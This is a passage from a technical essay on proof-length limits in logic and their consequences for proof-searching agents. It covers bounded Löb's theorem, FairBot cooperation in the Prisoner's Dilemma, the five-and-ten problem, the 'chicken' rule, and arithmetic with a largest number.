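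*S* can have polynomial proofs of Con(*n*) for *T* even when *T* is stronger than *S*. Pavel Hrubeš constructed true sentences that *S* can't prove but that can be added to *S* to give such a *T*. His sentences refer to their own proofs. Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example for PA, called "slow consistency". This is the statement that, for every *x* at which a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value, the fragment of PA numbered *x*, which has limited induction, is consistent. The function has a value at every *x*, but PA can't prove this. PA can't prove slow consistency either, but it can prove in polynomial length that adding it leads to no contradiction within *n* symbols. Freund and Pakhomov also show that their method fails for the ordinary Con(PA), so it doesn't refute the conjecture.

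Nobody has proved the conjecture either, and the difficulty is related to the classes NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Whether *T* is free of contradictions up to length *n* is a coNP question if we measure its size by *n*, because a proof of a contradiction is a certificate for "no".

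Suppose that NP and coNP are the same class. Then every "yes" to such a question also has a short certificate. Pudlák uses this to build a theory whose axioms include the true bounded consistency statements for every *T*, each padded with its certificate. A program can recognise the axioms by checking the certificates, and the theory has a polynomial-length proof of every true statement of this kind. This contradicts even the weaker conjecture. A proof of the conjecture would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, since NP and coNP would coincide if P equalled NP.

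*Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) restates the conjecture for finitely axiomatized theories and derives the same consequences for P and NP. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, connects the conjecture to the Busy Beaver function, which gives, for each *k*, the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *k* states can run before it halts. If a sound theory *S* has any true extension whose bounded consistency it can't prove in polynomial length, then it also can't do so for theories that state the exact value of this function at *k*, for all sufficiently large *k*. Monroe also shows that if *S* is finitely axiomatized and sequential, and the weak arithmetic S₂¹ proves that the consistency of *S* implies the consistency of *S* with a new axiom, then *S* has polynomial-length proofs of Con(*n*) for the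 extended theory. It is still unknown whether every sound theory has a true extension whose bounded consistency it can't prove in polynomial length.

All such results concern how proof length grows as *n* increases, so an agent with a fixed budget should be cautious about them. As *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) points out, we can always add a single statement, such as Con(1,000) for a stronger theory, as an axiom, like an entry in a look-up table. The proof is then one line long, however hard the general problem is, but someone has to know that the axiom is true.

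### What a proof budget does to Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply to an agent with a proof budget, because the theorem is about theories, and the sentences that the agent can prove within its budget don't form one. The obvious bounded version of the theorem is also false. For each particular *n*, PA proves Con(*n*), which amounts to "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most *n* symbols, then 0 = 1". But PA, if it is consistent, doesn't prove 0 = 1.

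PA proves "if *A* has a proof of at most *n* symbols, then *A*" for every sentence *A* and every particular *n*. If *A* has such a proof, PA proves *A*, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, PA proves that none of the finitely many candidates is a proof of *A*, and the conditional again follows. So a budget-limited agent can in principle trust its short proofs of any sentence.

Suppose that *T* doesn't prove *A*, but proves in *s* symbols that if *A* has a *T*-proof of at most *n* symbols, then *A*. Then *s* must be at least *n*^*e* for some *e* above 0, once *n* is large enough. To see why, add "not *A*" to *T*. The enlarged theory is consistent, and it proves in little more than *s* symbols that *A* has no *T*-proof of at most *n* symbols. Any contradiction in the enlarged theory can be turned into a *T*-proof of *A* that is only moderately longer, so the enlarged theory has proved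 its own consistency for proofs up to a length not far below *n*. The lower bound on *s* then follows from Friedman's bound.

Pudlák's upper bound, applied to the same enlarged theory, shows that a polynomial number of symbols is enough if *T* is finitely axiomatized and sequential. The agent can therefore justify trust in its proofs of *A* up to some length, but doing so uses some of its limited resources, and it needs more as that length grows. Without a length bound, no proof in *T*, however long, can justify this trust unless *T* already proves *A*.

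How large *n* has to be in this argument depends on *A*. That is a problem when *A* mentions the budget, because *A* then changes along with *n*. Andrew Critch encountered this problem when studying programs that search for proofs about each other. He explains in his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he could have cited Pudlák for a fairly quick proof if the programs hadn't often referred to the lengths of the proofs being written about them.

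*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* solves the problem with a theorem about a family of sentences *p*(*k*), one for each number *k*, with a limit on proof length *f*(*k*) that may grow with *k*.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose *T* proves that for all *k* above some *k*₁, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*) holds. Then there is a *k*₂ such that *T* proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above *k*₂.

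*T* must contain enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs, and it must have a notation that expresses the number *k* in about log *k* symbols. The limit *f*(*k*) must also grow fast enough, and with *h* as in Friedman's argument, it suffices that *f*(*k*) eventually exceeds *h*(*c* log *k*) for every constant *c*. If *h* is a polynomial, *f*(*k*) = *k* easily meets this condition.

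The proof follows Löb's, with an account of the lengths. Choose a function *g*(*k*) that grows faster than log *k*, but slowly enough that *h*(*g*(*k*)) stays well below *f*(*k*). By the diagonal lemma there is a formula *q*(*k*) that *T* proves equivalent to "if *q*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*)". *T* then reasons as follows, for large *k*:

1. Suppose *q*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols.
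2. Adding the equivalence for this particular *k* takes about log *k* more symbols and gives a proof of "if *q*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*)".
3. There is also a proof, of about *h*(*g*(*k*)) symbols, that *q*(*k*) does have such a proof.
4. Combining the two gives a proof of *p*(*k*) with fewer than *f*(*k*) symbols, so *p*(*k*) is true by the opening assumption.
5. So if *q*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*). This is equivalent to *q*(*k*), which *T* has now proved for all large *k*.
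6. The reasoning so far is a single proof of fixed length. To get *q*(*k*) for a particular *k*, we only have to insert *k*, which takes about log *k* symbols. For large *k* the result is shorter than *g*(*k*), and *T* can prove this.
7. Therefore *q*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, and *p*(*k*) follows by step 5.

Step 6 shows why the theorem doesn't apply to Con(*n*). The theorem requires one proof that covers all *k*, but PA proves each Con(*n*) separately, and the proofs get longer much faster than log *n*.

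For some programs, that proof follows from the source code. FairBot plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, with a budget of *k* symbols for the proof's length, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Let *p*(*k*) be the sentence that FairBot with budget *k* cooperates with a copy of itself. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *p*(*k*) is true. *T* can prove this from the source code for all *k* at once, so by the theorem the two copies cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* adds that two FairBots with different budgets also cooperate if both budgets are above some threshold and each program gets a small extra allowance for the size of its input.

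Löb's theorem still matters when proof length is limited. The limit makes it possible, with extra work, to justify trust in short proofs of one sentence at a time, but a proof that justifies such trust for every budget at once still has the consequence Löb described. The bounded version of the theorem covers only budgets above *k*₂, however, and a real agent's particular budget may be smaller.

A finite-domain theory can't express the hypothesis of the theorem, because it has no variable that ranges over infinitely many budgets. It can still describe a FairBot whose budget is well within its domain. If its axioms allow short general proofs about strings, and *N* is much larger than the codes of all the proofs involved, the seven steps don't seem to need numbers beyond *N*. Hibbard's theory would then prove that the two copies cooperate by the same argument as PA.

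## Proving which action one will take

Hibbard could dismiss d(*n*) and *a* as irrelevant to the agent's goals, but the agent's next action is relevant to them. A finite-domain theory that describes the agent's program is complete, so for each available action it proves either that the agent takes it or that the agent doesn't. PA can do the same for any program that halts, by tracing the run step by step. The agent may therefore find a proof of its next action before it has decided.

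### An agent that contradicts its own predictions

Suppose an agent can take action *a* or action *b*. It searches all proofs of at most *k* symbols for a proof of "the agent does not take *a*". If it finds one, it takes *a*. Otherwise it takes *b*.

If the theory has a proof of at most *k* symbols that the agent does not take *a*, the agent finds it and takes *a*, so the theory has proved a false sentence. A sound theory proves no false sentences, so the search fails and the agent takes *b*. The sentence "the agent does not take *a*" is therefore true. As with d(*n*), a complete theory proves this sentence, but every proof has more than *k* symbols.

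*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a program of this kind, AntiBot, to show that certifying a failed search can require a long proof. AntiBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will defect, and otherwise defects. If every failed search of this size could be certified in at most *k* symbols, there would be an equally short proof that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it.

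The rule can cover all of an agent's actions at once. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action. Vladimir Slepnev, who credits the idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself, calls this "playing chicken with the universe" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT, or updateless decision theory, chooses actions by what follows logically from choosing them. Slepnev's agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a sentence has a proof of any length. PA can neither prove nor rule out any of this agent's actions, so the agent never acts on the rule.

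A complete theory leaves no such gap. If there are two actions, it proves that the agent does not take one of them, and an agent that searches without limit would find this proof and take that action. So no sound finite-domain theory can describe an agent that applies the rule without a length limit. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) gives a version that an ordinary program can run, in which the agent searches for a fixed number of steps and contradicts any prediction it finds.

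### Five dollars or ten

The rule was meant to solve the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. To compare the two actions, the agent looks for proofs of "if I take 5, I get *x*" and "if I take 10, I get *y*", and chooses the action with the larger amount. It should find *x* = 5 and *y* = 10.

In logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false. If the agent takes 5, then "I take 10" is false, so every conditional that starts with it is true, including "if I take 10, I get 0".

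To see how the agent could act on this, suppose it considers pairs of conditionals in a fixed order, looks for a proof of each pair using at most *k* symbols, and acts on the first pair it can prove. The first pair is "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The second replaces the 0 with 10, the actual payoff. Let *p*(*k*) be the first pair for the agent with a budget of *k* symbols.

1. Suppose *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols.
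2. The agent finds it before considering any other pair, and takes 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first conditional is true. It does not take 10, so the second is true as well.
4. So if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, *p*(*k*) is true. The theory can prove this from the source code for all *k* at once.
5. By the parametric bounded Löb theorem, the theory proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some threshold. The proof is a general argument with the number *k* inserted, so for large *k* it fits into the budget.
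6. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

*Embedded Agency* gives the corresponding argument for an agent that takes 10 unless it can prove that 5 is better. This agent takes 10 if its proof-search budget is small, but takes 5 if the budget is large enough.

Duclaux and colleagues found the same mechanism in a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against every program once its budget is large enough, although Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had stated in a 2022 paper that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID proves the conditional, it defects, which makes the conditional true whatever the opponent does. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

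A finite domain doesn't help the five-and-ten agent. Consistency and soundness rule out only false theorems, and if the agent takes 5, the misleading conditional "if I take 10, I get *y*" is vacuously true for every amount *y*. A complete theory therefore proves it for every *y* that it can name. With a complete decision procedure, the agent could find out which note it takes, but not what the other note would have been worth. The Löbian argument should also carry over, as it did for FairBot, if the domain is much larger than the codes of the proofs involved.

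### The order of the search

The agent's choice can depend on the order of the list. If the honest pair comes first, the agent proves it easily and takes 10. The same happens if the agent checks all proofs from shortest to longest, because the honest pair has a very short proof. *Embedded Agency* warns that this result is fragile. If the payoffs are the same but are calculated in a complicated way, the honest proof becomes long, while a misleading proof can bypass the calculation.

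However, the Löbian argument is also harder to complete for such an agent. As *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* points out, the agent must prove both that the misleading pair has a proof and that no pair favouring 10 has an earlier one. The second is a claim that a search fails, and AntiBot shows that such claims can require longer proofs than the search covers. So the argument shows that a badly ordered search makes the agent take 5, but not that every proof-searching agent does.

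Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, determines exactly which search orders are safe for a simple class of agents with an oracle. For each action, the agent searches a list of possible payoffs in order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this payoff". The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the theory proves a false payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. It therefore proves every payoff on the list, and the agent records the first.

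If the list for the 10-dollar note starts with 0 and the list for the 5-dollar note starts with 5, this agent takes the 5-dollar note. Suppose instead that both lists start with a million dollars, which neither note pays. If the theory proved that the agent does not take the 5-dollar note, the agent would record a million dollars for that note and take it. This has the same effect as the rule of playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is certain to choose the best action, whatever the payoffs are, only if every list starts with an amount at least as high as any possible payoff.

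### What the rule protects against

An agent without an oracle can apply the rule up to a fixed proof length. Suppose the honest conditionals have proofs of at most *L* symbols. Before comparing the notes, the agent searches all proofs of up to *K* symbols, where *K* is a little more than 2*L*, for a proof that it does not take 5 or a proof that it does not take 10. If it finds either, it takes the note that the proof says it does not take.

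Suppose that "if I take 10, I get 0" also had a proof of at most *L* symbols. Combined with "if I take 10, I get 10", it would give a proof of "I do not take 10" with at most *K* symbols. The agent would find that proof and take 10, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore has no proof of up to *L* symbols for a misleading conditional about 10, and the same argument works for 5. If the agent compares the notes using proofs of up to *L* symbols, it finds only conditionals that give each note its actual value, and it takes 10. The Löbian argument fails at its second step, because a short proof of the misleading pair would now make the agent take 10.

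The designers have to know *L* in advance, which *A model of UDT without proof limits* calls the flaw of this method. A commenter on Nesov's post objected that *K* is part of the agent's program, so raising *K* may raise *L*. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though not in his own example. It doesn't happen with the two notes either, because their values don't depend on how the agent decides. It could happen if the payoff depends on what another program can prove about the agent.

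The rule also depends on soundness. If the designers mistakenly include the axiom "the agent never opens the valve", that axiom is a one-line proof that the agent does not open the valve, so the rule makes the agent open it.

Designers often build proof-based agents so that they can prove what the agents will do, and the rule limits such proofs even when the axioms are true. If the rule covers opening the valve, the agent's theory has no proof of up to *K* symbols that the agent will leave the valve shut. Designers who want this proof can look for a longer one or reason in a stronger theory, as with d(*n*). They can also exempt the valve from the rule, but then nothing prevents the agent from acting on misleading conditionals about the valve.

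Benson-Tilsen also worries that the rule makes the agent deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and that the agent may not keep the rule if it can rewrite its own program. Switching to probabilities doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is certain it won't take 10 has to divide by zero to calculate its expected payoff from taking 10. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may not be sensible. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent always turns left because it expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, in which case it expects many other things to go wrong too.

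### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

A self-fulfilling proof costs the agent five dollars in the five-and-ten problem, but it leads two FairBots to cooperate. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

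FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it if the theory is sound. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, which is surprising because one might expect them to wait for each other until their budgets run out. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

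Moshe Tennenholtz had already described a program in 2004 that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but an extra comment in the opponent's code makes it defect. Critch's result covers programs written in different ways. He calls an agent *A* with budget *k* fair if the theory proves that, whenever "the opponent cooperates with *A*" has a proof of at most *k* + *G*(*ℓ*) symbols, *A* cooperates. Here *ℓ* is the length of the opponent's program, and *G* is an extra allowance that grows somewhat faster than *ℓ* if the proof system is efficient.

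**Robust cooperation of bounded agents.** For any two fair agents *A* and *B*, there is a number *r* such that they cooperate with each other whenever both their budgets exceed *r*.

To prove this, let *p*(*k*) be the statement that *A* and *B* cooperate for all budgets above *k*. Given a short proof of *p*(*k*), one can prove that they cooperate for any two budgets above *k* by substituting those two numbers. The allowance leaves room for this step, so both agents cooperate because they are fair, and *p*(*k*) is true. Bounded Löb then implies that *p*(*k*) holds for all large *k*.

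The chicken rule can prevent this kind of cooperation. Suppose an agent applies the rule to both cooperating and defecting, searching proofs of up to *K* symbols. A few more symbols turn a proof that the agent cooperates into a proof that it does not defect, and the rule would then make it defect. So a FairBot that uses the same theory with a proof-length limit a little below *K* finds no proof that the agent cooperates, and therefore defects. Nesov points out that conditionals such as "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" may still have short proofs, so two agents that look for these might still reach an agreement.

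### What the 2026 results settle

Critch assumed that the proof system can verify its own proofs without using many symbols. Duclaux and colleagues removed this assumption for one system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions. They showed that if a sentence has a proof of *n* symbols, the system can prove that this proof exists using a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in *n*. A polynomial bound of any degree is enough for bounded Löb, so two FairBots with a large enough budget provably cooperate in this system. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of their Lean code.

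They also showed that FairBot defects against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, and that the mirror program cooperates, whatever their common budget. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. "FairBot defects" is true but has no proof within the budget, because the mirror program would have found such a proof and defected too.

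Nine of the 78 pairings in their main table remain open. In one, FairBot meets a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. The program searches for a proof that it is facing that opponent, and cooperates if the search fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove within *k* symbols that the program's own *k*-symbol search fails. If it can, the theory also proves Con(*n*), for an *n* slightly below *k*, in about *k* symbols. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists.

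No one knows how large a budget two FairBots need to cooperate. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

### Payor's shortcut

James Payor found a simpler argument for agents with a slightly different rule. In the notation used earlier for PA, it rests on this lemma:

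**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves "if Prov(Prov(*x*) → *x*), then *x*", then PA proves *x*.

1. By logic alone, *x* implies Prov(*x*) → *x*. By D1 and D2, PA therefore proves that if Prov(*x*), then Prov(Prov(*x*) → *x*).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives Prov(*x*) → *x*.
3. PA has now proved Prov(*x*) → *x*, so by D1 it also proves Prov(Prov(*x*) → *x*).
4. By the assumption again, PA proves *x*.

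Let *x* be "both agents cooperate", and let each agent cooperate if it can prove Prov(*x*) → *x*. The lemma's assumption follows from the agents' source code, so both cooperate. The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, whose bounded version took up most of the Lean code above.

A length limit makes this rule less safe. Against a program that always defects, *x* is false, so Prov(*x*) → *x* amounts to "*x* has no proof". A consistent theory cannot prove this if Prov covers proofs of every length, but if Prov covers only proofs of up to *m* symbols, the sentence is roughly Con(*m*), which has a proof. No known result shows that this proof is always too long for the agent, so a defector might exploit the agent.

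One can avoid this by having the agent try the limits *i* = 1, 2, 3, ... up to its budget. For each *i*, it looks for a proof of at most *i* symbols that its opponent cooperates if the agent's own cooperation has a proof within a somewhat larger limit. If it finds one, it cooperates, and a record of the successful search gives a proof of its own cooperation. If that proof fits within the larger limit, the condition is met, and by soundness the opponent cooperates.

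Two such agents, *A* and *B*, also cooperate with each other. If there is a proof of the required length that *A* cooperates, adding a few symbols turns it into a proof of the conditional that *B* is looking for, so *B* cooperates. The theory has a short proof of this fact, which is what *A* needs to cooperate, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

### When the domain is too small

All these arguments need a theory that can express "this sentence has a proof of at most *k* symbols". A finite-domain theory can't do this in the usual way if its largest number is far below the codes of such proofs.

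Such a theory might still describe two FairBots, for instance with a separate predicate for each memory cell at each step. It would be complete, so it would prove what they do. But suppose that without general statements about proofs, the only way to prove that a FairBot cooperates is to follow its search step by step. FairBot cooperates with its copy only after finding a proof that the copy cooperates, so a proof that follows the search must contain that proof and be longer than it. Every proof that one FairBot cooperates would then contain a shorter proof that the other does. There could be no shortest proof of cooperation, and therefore no proof at all. Neither FairBot finds a proof, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 2.

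The same shortage would keep the five-and-ten agent from being misled. Without the Löbian shortcut, a proof of the misleading pair would have to trace the agent's search up to the point where the agent finds that same proof. The agent would therefore find no such proof and would take 10.

If the objects of the domain are complete states of FairBot's memory, there are at least as many objects as strings of *k* symbols, because the memory must be able to hold any candidate proof. The domain is more likely to be too small if the designers merged states to make the theory manageable. For example, an abstraction that records only whether the opponent cooperates or defects leaves out the reasoning that would have led to cooperation.

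Programs can also cooperate without proofs. Levine describes a program that runs its opponent's code and bases its action on the result, but has a small probability of acting without a simulation so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. If each program cooperates outright with probability 1/100 and otherwise copies its simulated opponent's action, two of them always cooperate, after about 100 nested simulations on average. However, a program that always defects exploits them one time in a hundred.

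## When the size of the world is unknown

Hibbard's theory is complete because its axioms fix the size of the world. Yet agents in his book can also interact with an "unknown or partially unknown" finite environment. Whether this is a problem for completeness depends on what the agent doesn't know.

An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can try to prove statements that begin with "for every environment", because there are only finitely many environments with at most *S* states and the theory includes them among its objects. If the agent knows only that its world has at most a million objects, its theory has models of many sizes and is incomplete, but an algorithm can still decide which statements the theory proves by checking every model of every size up to a million.

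The method fails without an upper limit on the size of the world. Physics may not supply a limit, since the universe might keep gaining states, and a limit that the designers pick may be too low. Suppose, then, that the agent knows nothing about the size of its world except that it is finite.

### What holds in every finite world

This agent needs proofs that work for worlds of every finite size. For example, it might need to prove that a certain plan does no harm if the world obeys certain laws. The agent can check this claim in all the worlds with one object, then all those with two, and so on. The search will find a finite world where the claim is false if there is one, but otherwise it never ends.

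**Trakhtenbrot's theorem.** No algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether the sentence has a finite model.

The search for counterexamples lists every sentence that fails in some finite world, but no algorithm can list every sentence that holds in all of them. If one could, the agent could run it alongside the search and wait for its sentence to appear on one of the lists. A sentence has a finite model exactly when its negation fails in some finite world, so the agent could also decide which sentences have finite models, and no algorithm can do that. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) concludes that there is no reasonable deductive system for truth in all finite models. Gödel's completeness theorem provides one for truth in all models, finite and infinite, so excluding the infinite models makes the logic harder.

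A simpler language doesn't help much. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) includes a computer-checked proof that the problem is undecidable even when the language has only a single two-place predicate. In *An Extension of Trakhtenbrot's Theorem*, Jaakkola (2021) shows that the problem also remains undecidable for some languages that use only part of first-order logic but can still express everything it can about finite models. The result holds if one algorithm can recognise the language's sentences and another can combine any two of them with "and".

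The condition about "and" is necessary. Jaakkola describes a language in which each sentence, apart from one contradiction, includes the size of a finite model that satisfies it. Deciding whether a sentence has a finite model is then trivial. But an agent has to combine the things it knows, and if one sentence has a model with five objects and another has a model with seven, we still don't know whether any finite model satisfies both.

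### Arithmetic with a largest number

To reason about memory, time and programs, the agent needs some arithmetic. Hamkins (2025), in *A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism*, studies finite arithmetic (FA), which resembles PA but has a largest number, *N*. Its axioms are:

- **Order:** the numbers form a line that starts at 0 and ends at *N*, with no number between neighbours.
- **Successor:** *n* + 1 exists for every *n* below *N*.
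- **Addition and multiplication:** *n* + 0 = *n*, *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1, *n* × 0 = 0 and *n* × (*m* + 1) = *n* × *m* + *n*. In each equation, the left side exists if the right side does. Sums and products beyond *N* are undefined.
- **Induction:** if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever a number *n* below *N* has it, then all numbers have it.

The axioms leave the value of *N* open, so 5 + 5 exists exactly when *N* is at least 10. FA neither proves nor refutes "*N* is even", which is appropriate for an agent that doesn't know the size of its world. But it does prove that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* whenever the sum exists, and this holds in every finite world.

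The numbers from 0 to some *n*, with the usual operations wherever the result is at most *n*, are called a truncation of arithmetic. FA is true in every truncation with *n* at least 1. One might hope that it also proves everything that all these truncations have in common, but Hamkins shows that no theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognise proves exactly those sentences:

1. For any program *P*, let *H* be the sentence "some number codes a complete run of *P* that ends with *P* halting".
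2. If *P* halts, *H* is true in every truncation that is large enough to contain the code. If *P* runs forever, *H* is false in every truncation.
3. So "not *H*" is true in all truncations exactly when *P* never halts.
4. Suppose some recognisable set of axioms proved exactly the sentences true in all truncations. We could then run *P* and, at the same time, list all the proofs from these axioms. Eventually either *P* would halt or a proof of "not *H*" would appear.
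5. This would tell us of every program whether it halts, which Turing proved impossible.

An agent with *n* bits of memory can't decide halting for all *n*-bit programs, but a machine with about twice the memory can. When the programs have no memory limit, as here, no machine is large enough.

### Infinite worlds that satisfy the same axioms

By the completeness theorem, any sentence that FA doesn't prove is false in some model of FA. If the sentence is true in all truncations, that model must be infinite, because every finite model of FA is a truncation.

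A world with a largest number can be infinite. We can show this by adding to FA the axioms "*N* is greater than 1", "*N* is greater than 2" and so on without end. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these, and a large enough truncation satisfies any finite number of them. So the extended theory is consistent and has a model. In this model *N* is greater than every ordinary number, so no finite count leads from 0 to *N* or back.

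*The Concept of Truth in a Finite Universe* (Raatikainen, 2000) points out that a first-order theory that sets no maximum size for the world cannot rule out an infinite one, whatever other axioms it has. The agent knows only that its world is finite, and its language can't express this.

Some of the infinite models contain objects that no finite world has. If PA is consistent, so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", so this theory has a model. Some number in that model counts as the code of a PA proof of 0 = 1, although it is not an ordinary number and codes no real proof. If we cut the model off somewhere above this number, what remains satisfies FA. So if PA is consistent, FA doesn't prove that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, although this is true in every finite world.

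The program described earlier searches through the proofs in PA and closes a valve if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1. An agent that reasons in FA can't prove that the valve will stay open. An agent whose theory fixes *N* can in principle prove that the search finds nothing among the codes up to *N*, because there are only finitely many to check. Designers who make up a limit therefore give the agent a stronger theory than designers who admit that they don't know one.

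### Numbers beyond the limit

If the agent makes up a limit *N* that turns out too low, it can still describe numbers well above *N*. Hamkins takes the largest number *b* whose square exists (roughly √*N*) and writes larger numbers as five-digit strings in base *b*.

If *N* is 100, then *b* is 10, and the strings are the ordinary decimal numerals from 00000 to 99999. We can add 73,846 and 19,275 column by column. The last column gives 6 + 5 = 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The next gives 4 + 7 + 1 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1, and so on until we get 93,121. No column adds up to more than 19, so every step uses only numbers that exist in a world whose numbers end at 100. Multiplying by a single digit never requires more than 9 × 9 plus a carry of 8, which is 89. The largest number in the new system is 99,999, and adding 1 to it is undefined.

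The original world contains only the digits, so 73,846 is not an object in it. A statement about one large number abbreviates a statement about five small ones. For example, "for every large number *x*" abbreviates "for all *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* and *E* below *b*".

All the axioms of FA hold for these strings. For induction, suppose that 00000 has a property and that whenever a string has it, the next string does too. If some strings lacked the property, we could find the first of them by taking the smallest first digit among them, then the smallest second digit that can follow it, and so on through all five digits. The string before that one would have the property, so that one would have it too, which is a contradiction.

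In general, the strings represent numbers up to *b*⁵ − 1, or about *N*^(5/2), so an agent whose theory has *n*-bit numbers can reason about numbers of about 2.5*n* bits. Starting from 64-bit numbers, the construction gives 160 bits, and repeating it gives 400 and then 1,000. The first extension contains every sum and product of two numbers from the original theory.

This helps with the two FairBots, which defected when their theory's domain was too small to code the proofs they needed. Strings of digits can serve as the codes if the codes are only a few times longer than the numbers in the domain. This doesn't make the agent faster, because five digits below *b* still have *b*⁵ combinations. The method also can't reach 2^*N* with any fixed number of digits. If a theory's numbers go just high enough to count the agent's memory cells, they are still far too small to code everything the memory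 might contain.

### The link with bounded induction

Repeating the construction forever and combining all the stages gives an infinite set of numbers in which every sum and product exists. If *N* was an ordinary number, the result is the natural numbers. If *N* was larger than every ordinary number, the result contains *N*², *N*³ and so on, but not *N*^*N*, so it is not a model of PA.

It is always a model of a weaker theory, arithmetic with bounded induction, which is Robinson arithmetic plus induction for formulas in which every quantifier has an upper limit, as in "for all *x* up to *y*".

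**Paris's theorem.** Cutting off models of bounded induction gives exactly the models of FA.

The digit construction shows that every model of FA arises in this way. Conversely, cutting off a model of bounded induction at a number *n* gives a model of FA. "All numbers" in the smaller model means "all numbers up to *n*" in the larger one, so FA's induction axioms follow from bounded induction. The same argument shows why FA still held after we cut off the model with the supposed contradiction. Hamkins independently proved the theorem before learning that it was Jeff Paris's.

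It follows that FA proves a sentence exactly when bounded induction proves that the sentence holds below every cut-off. An agent that gives up PA because its world is finite, but doesn't know its size, ends up with a theory equivalent in this sense to one about infinitely many numbers. Bounded induction proves less than PA about fast-growing functions. For example, it proves that 2¹⁰⁰ exists, but not that 2ⁿ exists for every *n*.

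Hamkins examines potentialism, which stays finite but treats every limit as one that could be raised. No truncation of the natural numbers satisfies "every number has a successor", but they all satisfy "every number has a successor in some larger truncation". If we reinterpret "there exists" as "there could exist" and "for all" as "for all that could ever exist", every sentence about the infinite series of natural numbers becomes an equivalent claim about truncations. He concludes that this view differs little from accepting the infinite series outright. For Hibbard's purposes, the agent therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a finite world.

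### Truth in all sufficiently large worlds

The logician Marcin Mostowski suggested a weaker requirement. A formula represents a relation if, for any particular numbers, there is a size above which it gives the correct answer in every truncation. *Finite arithmetics* (Krynicki, Mostowski and Zdanowski, 2007) surveys what this makes possible.

The formula "some number codes a halting run of program *x*" represents halting in this sense. If *x* halts after a very long run, the formula is wrong in small worlds and right in all larger ones. If *x* never halts, the formula is right in every world. Halting is therefore representable, even though no algorithm can decide it. Mostowski proved that the representable relations are exactly those that an algorithm could decide by guessing and revising its guess finitely many times, though there may be no way to tell when it has reached its final guess.

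If the agent's world contains no halting run of *x*, the agent likewise can't tell whether *x* never halts or the world is too small to contain such a run. Mostowski's *Truth in the Limit* gives a similar result for the logic of growing finite domains, where an algorithm can learn a suitable set of axioms through such revisions but can't compute it.

Mostowski's approach also has a counterpart to Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. There is no arithmetical formula True such that, for each sentence *A*, "*A* if and only if True(*A*)" holds in all sufficiently large truncations. If there were, a version of the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to its own untruth in all sufficiently large truncations, which is a contradiction.

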